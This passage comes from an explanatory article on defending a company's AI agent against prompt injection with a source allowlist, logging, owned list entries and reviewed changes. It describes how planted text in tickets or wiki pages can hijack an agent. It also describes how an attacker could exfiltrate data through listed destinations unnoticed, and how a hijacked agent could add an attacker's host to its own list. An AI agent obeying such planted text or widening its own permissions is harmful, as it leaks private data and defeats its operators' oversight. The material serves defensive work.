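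The 3/n rule is more useful for planning tests. If about 300 attacks all fail, the company can claim a success rate below 1 percent for attacks of that kind, while 30 failures support only a rate below 10 percent. The company should have someone write at least some of the attacks for its own agent and revise them over several rounds. If the testers change their attacks after each failure, the attempts aren't independent and the rule no longer gives a proper bound, but the result is still better evidence about a targeted attacker than 300 stock attacks would be.

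### Whether the list is still worth having

A manager could fairly ask why the company should use an allowlist if it can't claim that the list protects against prompt injection. A strict list limits what the agent can do and needs maintenance for every new integration, and McKerchar points out that the work adds up across many agents.

A tenfold reduction in encounters with untargeted injections is a large benefit from a control that the company partly needs anyway to limit where data goes. The allowlist also leaves fewer sources to monitor. A small team can find out who writes in six sources, which nobody can do for the open web, and can learn within a day that one of them has turned on comments.

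An allowlist also makes the logs easier to interpret. An agent that may browse anywhere constantly contacts new hosts, so one more unfamiliar hostname means nothing. If an agent has six sources, a request to a seventh is either a gap in the list or a sign of trouble. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, and that failed tool or API calls could reveal the early attempts. The list therefore has some value even against a targeted attacker. If one hostile ticket in 20 (again an invented figure) leads to a refused request that somebody investigates, the chance that all 50 tickets go unnoticed is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. An attacker who uses only listed destinations, for example by asking for the data in a reply, would cause no refused requests.

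Clear logs require preparation. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, for companies already using agents. The guidance recommends recording every prompt, tool call and response in storage that nobody can alter, and collecting at least 30 days of normal activity before adjusting the rules that detect unusual behaviour. Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents are running during that month. Blocking everything outside the allowlist, however, works from the first day. The guidance says that "the model is never the control" and calls denying tool calls by default the most critical design pattern for securing agents.

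These benefits probably justify maintaining the list for an agent with a fixed job, like answering tickets. They may not for an agent that researches new topics everyday, and the company would do better to let that agent read widely and give it no private data. Either way, the list doesn't justify treating the agent's input as trusted. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the software company's agent still processes untrustworthy input, so it needs supervision or fewer powers.

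### Upkeep

A deployer's claims about an allowlist stay true only while someone maintains the list. Each entry should have a named owner, an expiry date, and a record of who can write to that source. The entries below are suggestions and don't come from any official standard.

| Entry | Owner | Expires | Who can write there | Review at once if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's documentation site | The engineer who uses the product | Before the domain's renewal date | The vendor's staff | Another company buys the vendor, or the site adds comments |
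| github.com | The lead engineer | After 90 days | Anyone with an account | The agent starts following a new project |
| Package registry | The lead engineer | After 90 days | Any publisher | A supplier reports stolen credentials |
| Company wiki | The head of IT | After 90 days | All employees | Someone turns on guest access |
| Shared drive | The head of IT | After 90 days | Employees, and partners whose files they save | A new partner gets a folder |
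| Support ticket queue | The support manager | After 90 days | Anyone | The agent gets a new tool |

The ticket queue's allowlist entry also needs an expiry date, even though the company will certainly renew it. At each renewal, the company can check what the agent is able to do after reading a ticket, and whether that has grown since the last review.

The owner also needs to know why the team dismissed certain worries. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater with its rationale, its severity and the assumption behind the judgement, and argues that this matters most when someone dismisses a defeater. The card for the wiki might read: "An outsider could edit a page. We dismissed this because guest accounts are off. If we are wrong, an outsider could influence code changes." If an administrator turns on guest accounts for a contractor a year later, the card shows which argument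 no longer holds. Without the card, the new team would probably know only that somebody had once considered the wiki safe.

Some changes affect every entry at once. A new version of the agent's software can change what the filter covers, and a new model can change how often the agent obeys planted text. A company that switches to a weaker model to save money may expose itself to attacks already written for more robust ones. In the contest that CAISI analysed, attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, while the reverse wasn't true.

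Additions need as much care as removals, since the weakest-entry rule means a single addition can undo the work done on all the other entries. McKerchar suggests handling changes to an agent's tools and network rules as pull requests. The agent may propose a new host, automatic checks look for obvious faults, and a person reviews and merges the request. GitHub can enforce who can approve changes. The software company would have to keep the list in a repository its agent can't push to. If the list were in the same repository as the product's code, a hijacked agent could add an attacker's host in one of its small fixes.

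The reviewer has to understand what they are approving, and a completed form doesn't prove that they do. Barrett and colleagues worry that documents written under time pressure or by AI can look coherent when nobody understands them. They propose testing whether decision-makers can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the case they sign, though they haven't yet tried the tests on anyone. For an allowlist entry, the owner could start by naming who can currently change what the agent reads there, and what the agent could do as a result.
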